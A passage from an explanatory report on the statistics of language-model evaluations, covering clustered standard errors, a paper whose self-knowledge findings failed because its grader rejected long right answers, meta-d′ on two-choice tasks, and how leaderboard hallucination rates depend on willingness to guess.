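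The evaluation set had 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. Bayizere did not estimate ρ, but nine clusters can provide no more information than 9/ρ independent rows. That limit is 180 rows if ρ is as low as 0.05, and 30 if it is 0.3. A clinic needs the program to recognise urgency in sentences it has not seen, and the sample for testing that is the nine sentences. The rows test a narrower claim, that the program's verdict stays the same when the greeting changes.

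Tests of self-knowledge have several sources of correlation, and each limits a different claim. Sampling the same question repeatedly reduces the effect of random token choices on its average grade. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the grades for each question and then calculating the standard error across questions. An interval based only on repeats estimates how much the score would change on a rerun of the same questions, so it is too narrow for a claim about new questions.

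This mistake affects published rankings. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests models on 89 command-line tasks, and the intervals on its leaderboard include only the variation between reruns. Those intervals don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recalculated them to include variation between tasks and between the programs that connect a model to the computer. The new intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

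In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote 30 questions, each in six wordings, to test whether a model seeks resources for itself. Kaplan treats these as a sample of 30, not 180, and resamples whole questions. The extra wordings make each question's result less dependent on one phrasing, but they don't make the 30 questions more representative.

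The wording of the instruction is a different problem, because every question in the test usually shares it. The whole test is then a single cluster, and so it is if one model grades all the answers. Leaving out interactions, the variance of an average score has the form

variance = (question variance)/N + (prompt variance)/V + (grader variance)/J

where V is the number of prompt wordings and J the number of graders. More questions shrink only the first term. In Messing's simulation of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of model answers, a model replaced the voters. The usual 95% interval had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 it contained the true value only 78% of the time. More data had narrowed the interval around the result of one prompt and one grader.

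Kaplan summarises Messing's results as showing that standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. Messing's figures include 43% for a safety benchmark and 57% for MMLU. A standard error that is 57% too small must be multiplied by 2.3 to correct it. But the MMLU figure includes variation between the models tested, so it overstates the problem for anyone measuring a single model.

Questions about the same passage, or from the same template, count as a cluster whenever the claim covers new passages or templates, which it nearly always does. It is less clear when questions on the same topic count as a cluster. Yeom and colleagues resampled MMMLU questions within each of four subject groups, so every resample had the same mix of subjects. This is right for a claim about those four groups. For a claim about knowledge in general, the subjects are also a sample, so a researcher would have to resample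 them too, and four groups are far too few for that.

### Clustered standard errors

Miller's clustered standard error adjusts for correlation without a separate estimate of ρ, and clusters can have different sizes. The procedure is:

1. Subtract the average grade from every grade.
2. Add up these differences within each cluster.
3. Square each cluster's total and add up the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of answers.

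For example, suppose a model answers five questions about each of four passages and gets 5, 4, 1 and 0 right. The average grade is 0.5, so the cluster totals are 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5. Their squares add up to 17, so the standard error is √17 / 20 ≈ 0.21. The usual formula gives 0.11 because it doesn't account for right answers tending to come from the same passages.

Miller measured the difference on three real benchmarks with Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column is calculated from the ratio of the two standard errors.

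| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ usual error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | About 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | About 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | About 710 |

RACE-H has the fewest questions per passage and loses the least. The MGSM ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28, so the 0.3 in the template example is realistic.

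When there are few clusters, the method usually gives a standard error that is too small. With only one cluster, the differences from the average add up to zero, so the standard error is zero. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has an actual rate of 8 to 12%.

Part of the remedy is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution, whose degrees of freedom are the number of clusters minus one. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, Anglin (2026) simulated texts written by the same people and found that accurate intervals required both this change and the effective sample size. For four passages the multiplier is 3.18. The margin in the example becomes 0.66, so the interval runs from 0 to 1 and rules out no level of accuracy on new passages.

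### Resampling whole clusters

Clustered standard errors work for averages such as accuracy and the Brier score. Reliability and resolution have no equally simple formula, so the practical method is to bootstrap whole clusters instead of single answers. Each resample has as many clusters as the test and includes all the answers from each cluster drawn. The researcher then recomputes the base rate and the share of right answers at each confidence level, and uses them to calculate reliability and resolution.

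The earlier calculation for model B used Siegert's variance formulas and treated the model's 100 answers as independent. It put the model's resolution of 0.04 at 2.5 standard deviations above zero. If the answers had come from 20 passages with five questions each, and a correlation of 0.3 within passages, the design effect would have been 2.2. Applying that design effect to resolution would raise the standard deviation from 0.016 to about 0.024, which would put resolution only 1.7 standard deviations above zero.

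Clusters also raise the calibration error that a perfectly calibrated model shows by chance. With 1,000 independent questions and ten equally filled bins, its average ECE is about 0.03. With 1,000 questions from 100 templates and a correlation of 0.3, it could be as high as 0.06 if all the questions from a template fall in the same bin. Consistency bars are too narrow for clustered questions, because the simulation behind them draws each grade independently.

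Four clusters can produce only 35 different resamples, so the interval is crude as well as too narrow. If all the answers at one confidence level come from two or three clusters, some resamples will have no answers at that level. Each resample also adds random variation, which pushes the reliability term up, so an interval that stays above zero does not prove miscalibration.

Anglin compared this method with a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws clusters and then draws answers within each one. The hierarchical version was more accurate when each person had written a moderate number of texts, but its intervals were too wide when each had written only a few.

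### The correlation has to be that of the score

Each day's weather resembles that of the days around it, so the days don't fall into separate clusters. If the correlation is r between neighbouring days, r² between days two apart, and so on, then n days provide about as much evidence as n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent days. With an r of 0.2, the 92 days of rain forecasts in Niamey would be equivalent to about 61 independent days.

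Jarman and Smith describe how Wilks (2010) compared estimates of the skill of rain forecasts from independent events with estimates from a series of dependent ones. Dependence increases the variance of the Brier score, so the usual intervals are too narrow. The effect is stronger for rarer events. It is also stronger for accurate forecasts, because good forecasts of correlated events must themselves be correlated. *Asymptotic Variance of Brier (Skill) Score in the Presence of Serial Correlation* (2015) derives variances that are valid when the dependence is weak.

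The formula should use the correlation between scores, because correlated weather does not always produce correlated scores. Jarman and Smith give an artificial system whose successive states are correlated while the forecast scores are not, and another where the reverse is true.

The same distinction applies to language models. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on the easy half of a test's passages and 50% on the hard half. Grades within a passage then have a correlation of 0.04/0.21 ≈ 0.19 (the variance between passages divided by the total variance). With ten questions per passage, the design effect for accuracy is 2.7. But if the model always states a confidence of 0.9 on the easy passages and 0.5 on the hard ones, the differences between confidence and grade are independent, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy has a design effect of 1. A test can therefore be too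 small to measure accuracy on new passages but large enough to check calibration.

### Hierarchical models for small tests

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests with clustered questions, using 3 to 100 questions in all. Neither the usual intervals nor those from clustered standard errors contained the true accuracy as often as they should. The alternative is a Bayesian model with a level for clusters:

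1. The overall accuracy θ can be anything from 0 to 1, with equal prior probability.
2. Each cluster has its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ). The average is θ, and a larger d means that clusters differ less.
3. Each answer is right with its cluster's accuracy.

The intraclass correlation ρ in this model is 1/(d + 1), so a d of 2.3 gives a ρ of about 0.3. Software finds which values of θ and d are plausible given the grades, and the middle 95% of the values for θ form the interval. Uncertainty about ρ widens the interval, which can't extend below 0 or above 1.

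With few clusters, the data provide little information about d, so the result depends on what the researcher assumed about it. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, d had an average of 1, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.5. Someone who assumed a much larger d would get a narrower interval from the same grades. The simulated data also came from this kind of model, which real questions may not follow. The model covers only accuracy, and measuring calibration and resolution would require a model that also describes how accuracy varies with confidence within each cluster, which takes more data to fit.

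### New questions or more samples per question

A researcher who can afford 1,000 model calls could ask 1,000 questions once or 100 questions ten times. Miller splits the variance of a grade into a part between questions, which comes from their difficulty, and a part within questions, which comes from the model's random choices. Only the within-question part shrinks with repeats. With n questions and K samples of each,

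variance of the average = (between + within/K)/n

If the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. For 1,000 calls:

| Samples per question | Questions | Standard error of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.032 |

For the same total number of calls, sampling each question ten times instead of once doubles the standard error. The repeated samples of each question form a cluster, with a correlation of 1/3 in this example, and the design effect formula gives the same result. As long as questions differ in difficulty, a call on a new question reduces the standard error more than another call on an old one.

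If writing a new question costs q times as much as a call, the best number of samples per question becomes √(q × within/between). In the example that is √(2q), so a question that costs as much as 50 calls is worth asking ten times. Repeats also help when a benchmark has no more questions to offer. Miller's example has 198 questions and two models whose results are moderately correlated. Taking ten samples per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Measuring sampling agreement always requires repeats, but a claim about how well it predicts correctness still depends on the number of questions.

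Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, removes the within-question variance but can increase the variance between questions. The model then gets each true-or-false question either always right or always wrong. If its chance of a right answer had been spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions cannot reduce it.

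Once the questions are paid for, spending the remaining budget on more prompts and graders usually helps more than spending it on repeats. For a safety benchmark with 141 items, Messing projected that using three prompts and three graders instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and running everything eight times would raise the cost to 120 times the original and cut the error by only another 3%. Didenko and colleagues cite a similar result, where increasing the number of repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient from 0.347 to 0.365.

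To plan a test with clusters, a researcher can multiply the number of answers needed for independent questions by the design effect. For example, it takes 316 independent answers to detect that answers given at 90% confidence are right only 85% of the time. If each template supplies ten answers with a correlation of 0.3, it takes about 1,170 answers from 117 templates. The researcher needs a pilot test to estimate the correlation beforehand. Miller advises drawing whole clusters for the pilot, because a random selection of single questions would contain few pairs from the same cluster.

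## A study of 224,000 trials whose main finding did not survive

Correlated questions weaken a large test, but a large test can also produce wrong findings. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) asked each of four open models 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. The paper has had three versions, and the main findings of the first two failed for different reasons.

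| Version | Measure of self-knowledge | Main finding | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, March 2026 | Ratio of meta-d′ to d′ | This ratio ranks the models in the opposite order to AUROC | The ratio has no meaning for open-ended answers |
| 2, July 2026 | Share of uncertainty removed | More accurate models have less informative confidence (rank correlation −1.00) | The grader rejected many right answers |
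| 3, 30 July 2026 | Share of uncertainty removed, after regrading | The correlation is −0.80 on one question set and 0.00 on the other | |

The models were Mistral-7B, Gemma 2 9B and two versions of Llama-3-8B, one pretrained and one trained as an assistant. Of the 8,000 questions, 5,000 came from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log probability of the tokens in an answer. The trials repeated the same questions at seven temperatures, but version 1 compared the models at only one of them, so its main comparison on TriviaQA used 20,000 of the 224,000 trials.

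### What meta-d′ measures in a two-choice task

Meta-d′ comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make decisions from noisy evidence. Suppose a model has to say whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence gives the model some amount of evidence x, which is higher on average for positive sentences and varies around its average in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The model answers "positive" when x is above a threshold, called the criterion. The distance between the two averages is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

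d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, and the false alarm rate is the share of negative sentences it calls positive. The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

An ideal observer would be more confident the further x is from the criterion, so the theory predicts how well confidence should separate right answers from wrong ones at any d′. Meta-d′ is the d′ at which the ideal observer's confidence would separate them as well as the model's confidence does. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.75, which means the model's confidence uses only part of the evidence behind its choices.

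The ratio is attractive because AUROC depends on how good the model is at the task. An ideal observer would have an AUROC of about 0.66 at a d′ of 1, 0.80 at 2, and 0.90 at 3. A model can therefore get a higher AUROC by doing the task better, without any improvement in self-knowledge.

### Why open-ended answers push the ratio towards 1

A question like "Who was the third president of the United States?" doesn't offer two options, so there is no hit rate or false alarm rate. Version 1 used right and wrong answers in place of the two types of sentence. It sorted the answers into eight groups by token probability, then treated the four groups with the highest probabilities as if the model had output "right" and the other four as if it had output "wrong".

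Both parts of the ratio then come from the same numbers. Suppose the confidence scores of wrong answers average 0 and those of right answers average 1.4, and both are normal with a standard deviation of 1. A cut at 0.7 has 76% of right answers and 24% of wrong ones above it, which gives a d′ of 1.4. A cut at 1.7 has 38% and 4.5% above it, which also gives 1.4. The ratio compares the d′ from the middle cut with the d′ from the others, so it has to be 1, apart from chance and any departure from these normal curves.

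The results of version 1 fit this explanation:

| Model | AUROC | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.861 | 0.852 | 0.77 to 0.94 |
| Llama-3, pretrained | 0.843 | 1.048 | 0.95 to 1.15 |
| Llama-3, assistant | 0.838 | 0.983 | 0.89 to 1.08 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.752 | 1.048 | 0.91 to 1.19 |

Three of the four intervals include 1. The exception is Mistral. The calculation assumes equal spread, and Mistral departs furthest from that assumption among the three models whose spread Cacioli measured in an earlier study. The rankings were also not "fully inverted", contrary to version 1, because the Llama assistant is third on both measures and the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.63.

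In a July 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues repeated the inverted rankings and the advice to prefer models with a high ratio when an application depends on confidence. Version 2 withdrew the ratio shortly afterwards.

Relying on the ratio also misdirected an experiment. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) chose science as the topic where the Llama assistant most needed extra training, because its ratio was lowest there, at 0.79. The training did not measurably improve meta-d′ on science questions. On a new set of 3,000 questions, storing the model's parameters in a different number format changed the ratio for arts and literature from 0.61, the lowest of four topics, to 1.54, the highest. The order of the topics by AUROC stayed the same.

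Cacioli attributes the reshuffling to the number format. But science had the lowest ratio on the original questions and the highest, 1.35, on the new ones in the same format, so the ratio also seems to be unstable across question sets. This is partly because d′ was below 0.5 for some topics, and dividing by a small, uncertain number magnifies the error in the ratio.

### The share of uncertainty that confidence removes

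Version 2 replaced the ratio with a measure that doesn't need a two-way choice. It is based on *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023), which proposed measuring how much information confidence gives about whether an answer is right. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* tested measures of this kind on people matching faces.

With a base rate of ā, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, before seeing its confidence, is the entropy

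h(ā) = −ā log₂ ā − (1 − ā) log₂(1 − ā)

After seeing the confidence, it is the average entropy within the confidence levels, Σ (n_k/N) h(a_k). The measure is the share of the original uncertainty that has gone:

share removed = [h(ā) − Σ (n_k/N) h(a_k)] / h(ā)

Model B from the weather forecasting example got 70 of 100 questions right, with 90% right at one confidence level and 50% at the other. Knowing its confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether an answer is right by 17%, from 0.88 to 0.73 bits. Model A gave every answer the same confidence, so knowing its confidence doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all. This measure is closely related to resolution divided by the uncertainty term, a ratio that is 19% for B.

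Like resolution, the share tends to be too high in small samples. As a control, Cacioli shuffles the grades at random among the answers and calculates the share again. Shuffling breaks any link between confidence and correctness, so the average over many shuffles is the share that chance alone produces. With eight groups, that average would be about 5% for 100 questions and 0.1% for 5,000.

By this measure, confidence was more than twice as informative in some models as in others, and the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. Version 2 already cautioned that this pattern might arise simply because a better model's remaining errors are harder to detect.

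The correlation of −1.00 was also weak evidence for a pattern across models. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders. If accuracy and informativeness were unrelated, 2 of those 24 orders would give a perfect correlation in either direction, so one would occur 8% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, and asking each model more questions would not change it. A correlation at least as strong as the −0.80 found after regrading would occur a third of the time.

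### A grader that rejected long answers

The automatic grader accepted a reply if it was at least 85% similar to an entry on a list of accepted answers. The similarity score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of the two texts. "Thomas Jefferson, who served from 1801 to 1809" scores only 52% against "Thomas Jefferson", so it would count as wrong. A reply could add at most five characters to "Thomas Jefferson" and still be accepted.

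Version 3 compares the software's gradings with 1,200 human gradings. The software had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mostly in long replies.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), which supplied the data for three of the four models, had already reported that the grader missed 30.1% of right answers overall. It argued that comparisons were safe because a question would get the same wordy answer at every temperature. That is reasonable for comparing temperatures within one model, but models differ in how wordy they are. If both papers used the same 1,200 human gradings and the three models gave similar numbers of right answers, the third model's miss rate was only about 11%.

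Cacioli had also checked whether the results changed when the similarity threshold moved between 80% and 90%, and they barely did. But this check could not detect the error, because a reply that scores 52% fails at every threshold in that range.

### How missed answers distort the scores

Suppose a model states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. If the grader marks a fifth of its correct answers as wrong, the measured accuracy is 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%, and a perfectly calibrated model looks 16 percentage points overconfident. If the true accuracy is a and the grader marks a fraction m of correct answers as wrong, the false overconfidence is a × m, provided the grader rarely accepts wrong answers.

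More questions do not reduce this error. The typical total error in the measured accuracy combines the standard error with the bias, as √(standard error² + bias²):

| Questions | Standard error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 points | 16 points | 16.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 16 points | 16.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 16 points | 16.0 points |
| 224,000 | 0.1 points | 16 points | 16.0 points |

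The larger test is more misleading in one respect, because its narrow interval makes the wrong value look certain. Human grading is a much better use of effort. From a sample containing 200 of the model's right answers, human graders would estimate the miss rate at about 20%, with a standard error of 2.8 points. Dividing 0.64 by 0.80 recovers the true accuracy to within about 3 points. The sample has to include replies that the software rejected, and each model needs a separate sample.

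When a grader marks right answers wrong, confidence also looks less informative, because the answers counted as wrong include some that are right. The table below covers three imaginary models, each with a true AUROC of 0.80, and a grader that marks a random fifth of each model's right answers wrong.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of "wrong" answers that are right | Measured AUROC |
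|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 17% | 0.75 |
| 80% | 64% | 44% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 72% | 64% | 0.61 |

All three models are equally good at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, but the most accurate one appears to be the worst at it. A grader with the same miss rate for every model can therefore produce the pattern that version 2 reported. It is uncertain whether that happened here, because the real miss rates differed between models, which can also change how the models rank by accuracy.

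The effect of grading errors therefore depends on what a researcher is comparing. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) considers different confidence signals for the same answers. Grading errors unrelated to the signals lower their AUROCs but should not change their order, whereas errors related to a signal can favour it. For instance, the probability of a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer, and many text-matching graders also mark long answers down, so this probability can predict the grade partly because it reflects length.

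Santilli and colleagues tested six confidence methods with seven graders, and the ranking of the methods depended on the grader. Using reply length as the confidence signal was competitive with real methods when the graders were based on matching words, but came last when the graders were language models. The language-model graders also agreed best with people on 450 answers that four annotators had each checked. But a model that supplies both the confidence and the grades may make related errors in the two. Cacioli's averaging of the token probabilities reduces the influence of length but may not remove it.

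Grading errors can also differ between the conditions of an experiment. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a wrong hint in the prompt seemed to reduce the number of right answers from 154 out of 400 to none. That drop of 38.5 percentage points is about 16 standard errors, too large to be explained by chance. But every reply marked wrong contained the right answer, followed by a source marker that the prompt had asked for and the grader did not expect. Once the researchers removed the marker, all 800 replies were right. The hint had only changed how often the model included the marker.

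The shuffled-data control does not protect against any of this. It estimates how much information would appear by chance with the grades as they are, so it does not remove the effect of a link between grading errors and confidence.

### What survived the regrading

Two of Cacioli's findings held up in version 3, although some grading error remains. One is that models monitor themselves poorly on science questions. Before the regrading, confidence was least informative on science for three of the models and on geography for Gemma. The Llama assistant also had its lowest AUROC on science in both number formats, 0.62 and 0.64, compared with 0.71 and 0.68 on arts and literature. The gap is about three standard errors in the first format but little more than one in the second.

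Grading could still explain part of the weakness, since many science answers are numbers. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, an AI reviewed 12 replies that had been marked wrong. Six gave the right number but added a unit or description, such as "115 students", where the answer list had only the number.

The other surviving result is more useful. Keeping only the half of the answers with the highest confidence raises accuracy by 17 to 26 percentage points for at least three of the models. Before regrading, Gemma went from 60.0% to 77.4%, a gain of 17.4 points, where perfect sorting would have gained 40. The pretrained Llama went from 42.8% to 68.1%, a gain of 25.3 points out of a possible 42.8.

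Grading errors affect this result less than they affect the comparison between models. If the grader misses a share m of right answers regardless of confidence, it multiplies both accuracies by 1 − m, which makes the measured gain smaller than the true one. Misses could create a false gain only if they were concentrated among low-confidence answers. With 2,500 TriviaQA answers in the kept half, the standard error is about 1 point, so gains of this size are not due to chance.

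### Two-choice tasks with up to 20,000 trials

Meta-d′ works better on the kind of task for which psychologists designed it. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium three tasks with two possible answers:

- Sentiment: is this sentence from a review positive or negative? (20,000 trials per model)
- Source: did this sentence come from speech or writing? (10,000 trials)
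- Missing word: has someone deleted a "the" from this sentence? (10,000 trials)

After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

| Model | Task | d′ | Ratio of meta-d′ to d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sentiment | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Source | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | Missing word | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | Sentiment | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | Source | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
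| DeepSeek | Missing word | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | Sentiment | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mistral | Source | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral | Missing word | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine ratios are clearly below 1, so the models' confidence leaves out some of the evidence behind their choices. GPT-5's ratio hardly changes between tasks, while its AUROC varies from 0.73 to 0.87. The two measures can also give opposite rankings. Mistral on the source task has a higher ratio than DeepSeek on the sentiment task, but a much lower AUROC.

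AUROC is more relevant than the ratio for someone deciding which answers to check. On the missing-word task, Mistral's AUROC is 0.55, so its confidence barely helps to find the errors, even though its ratio of 0.69 sounds respectable. The ratio indicates how much the model's confidence could improve without the model getting better at the task itself. It also depends on the assumptions of signal detection theory, and Servajean and Servajean note that recent work has challenged the belief that it is independent of d′.

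Grading is much simpler here than with open-ended answers because the software only compares one of two responses with a label. The labels for the missing-word task are certain, since the researchers deleted the words themselves. The sentiment labels come from people and may contain mistakes. A d′ of 3.24 corresponds to about 95% accuracy, so if 2% of the labels were wrong, they could account for around 40% of the apparent errors and lower the AUROC just as missed answers do.

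### Differences too small to matter

With this many trials, even trivial differences become statistically significant, meaning only that chance is an unlikely explanation for them. If two models each answer a separate set of 10,000 questions and get about 80% right, their accuracy must differ by 1.1 percentage points to pass the usual 5% threshold. With a million questions each, the threshold falls to 0.11 points, a difference few users would care about.

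Servajean and Servajean therefore set a range of differences that they consider too small to matter: ±0.05 for AUROC and for the logarithm of the ratio (about 5% of the ratio), and ±0.1 for d′. They compare the 95% interval for each difference with this range:

| 95% interval for the difference | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely outside the range | Large enough to matter | Ratio on sentiment: GPT-5 0.86, DeepSeek 0.69 |
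| Partly inside | Inconclusive | Ratio on source: GPT-5 0.87, Mistral 0.77 |
| Entirely inside | Negligible | AUROC on sentiment: GPT-5 0.87, Mistral 0.85 |

All three differences in the examples are statistically significant. The last one is about 0.022, with an interval of roughly 0.011 to 0.034, so it is almost certainly real but too small to matter by this standard. More trials would settle the inconclusive case by narrowing its interval. The choice of limits is a matter of judgement and depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The limits also can't correct a bias, since the false effect of the hint was far larger than any reasonable limit.

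A study of three or four models can describe those models precisely, but a claim about models in general requires more models. Detecting a true correlation of 0.8 between accuracy and informativeness with 80% power takes about 10 models, and detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 29. These estimates hold only if the models are independent. Two versions of Llama-3-8B that share their pretraining add less information than two unrelated models would, no matter how many questions each answers.

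## Public leaderboards: what an abstention rate shows

Public leaderboards cover many more models than most studies do. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a leaderboard from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, covered 86 models when it launched in October 2026. The test consists of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. A model that knows what it knows should answer the questions it would get right and decline the rest. The test's "hallucination rate" depends on both this ability and how willing a model is to guess, though readers often take it as a measure of the ability alone.

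### How AA-Omniscience scores answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has a short, exact answer such as a date or a name. The models have no web search or other tools. They are prompted to make it clear when they don't know, because this is better than a wrong answer. Another model grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

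The current version has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, and added new ones, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

If a model gives c right answers, p partly right and i wrong, and declines a questions, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

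The hallucination rate leaves right answers out of the denominator, so it isn't the share of a model's answers that are false. If a model gets 68% of all questions right, a hallucination rate of 59% means that it gives a wrong answer to 59% of the other 32%, or about 19% of all questions.

### The rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, the setting for the longest reasoning. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. At high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% and Gemini 4 Argon's was 4%. The headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate", although Argon's rate was lower.

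The net scores give a different picture. The table below covers three models with enough published figures to work out the rest. For Carbon and Opus, the shares of right and wrong answers follow from the hallucination rate and the net score. For Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, the hallucination rate follows from the accuracy and the net score.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
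|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Fable's hallucination rate is six times Carbon's, but its net score is only 8 points lower. Out of 3,000 questions, Fable gets about 280 more right than Carbon and about 520 more wrong. A user who can easily check answers might prefer Fable, while a user who can't would be safer with Carbon, which is right about 93% of the time when it answers.

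These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Carbon's rate is based on about 1,240 questions, so its standard error is about 1 point. The 4-point gap between Astra and Sol is less certain, because it is less than two standard errors if each model failed to answer about 1,000 questions correctly.

A model's hallucination rate can also rise when it learns more, because the denominator includes only the questions it got wrong or declined. Suppose a model gets 2,040 questions right and 660 wrong and declines 300, which is roughly Fable's record. Its hallucination rate is 660/960, or 69%. If it then learned the answers to all 300 questions it had declined, the rate would rise to 660/660, or 100%, although it gave no more wrong answers than before. Its score on the Intelligence Index, the company's overall ranking, would fall. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the index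 and the share of non-hallucinations a weight of 5%, so the model would gain 1.0 point for accuracy and lose 1.6 points for hallucination.

A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are reliable. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. These figures imply that when they answered, GPT-5 was right about 44% of the time and Haiku about 42%, although Jackson and colleagues put Haiku among the models with "higher reliability".

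Grading errors matter more for the hallucination rate than for accuracy. Under the strict grading instructions, "1.5" is wrong if the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library. Suppose a model gets 70% right and 10% wrong and declines 20%, so its hallucination rate is 33%. If the grader wrongly rejects one in 20 of its right answers, its measured accuracy falls by 3.5 points, but its hallucination rate rises by 7, to 40%.

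Companies also use the name "hallucination rate" for different measures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% on the day of its launch in September. Artificial Analysis measured 59% for that model's successor in November. The two tests must differ greatly in their questions or definitions, since such a large change between the models is implausible.

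### One signal, two thresholds

A simple example shows how much of the abstention rate can come from willingness to guess. Suppose a language model knows the answers to half the questions and has an internal confidence signal. The signal averages 1 on questions the model knows and 0 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average. The distance between the averages, d′, is 1, and the signal's AUROC is 0.76. The model answers whenever the signal is above a threshold.

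With a threshold of −0.23, the model answers 89% of the questions it knows and 59% of those it doesn't. It gives wrong answers to 29.6% of all questions and declines 25.9%, so its hallucination rate is 29.6/(29.6 + 25.9), or 53%. With a threshold of 1.23, it answers 41% of the questions it knows and 11% of those it doesn't, and the rate falls to 7%. The table shows these and some other cases, with results for 1,000 questions.

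| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1, threshold −0.23 | 445 | 296 | 259 | 53% | 15 |
| d′ = 1, threshold 0.5 | 346 | 154 | 500 | 24% | 19 |
| d′ = 1, threshold 1.23 | 205 | 55 | 740 | 7% | 15 |
| d′ = 2, threshold 0 | 489 | 250 | 261 | 49% | 24 |
| No signal, answers one question in ten at random | 50 | 50 | 900 | 5% | 0 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |

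The hallucination rates of 53% and 7% come from the same signal, with the same net score. The model with the best signal has a rate of 49%, while a model with no self-knowledge gets 5% by rarely answering. The hallucination rate alone therefore can't rank models by self-knowledge.

Something like the last two rows may have happened on the leaderboard for the earlier version of the test. The lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis listed there was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that size knows few of the answers, so it could get such a rate just by declining to answer nearly every question.

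### Penalties and the break-even confidence

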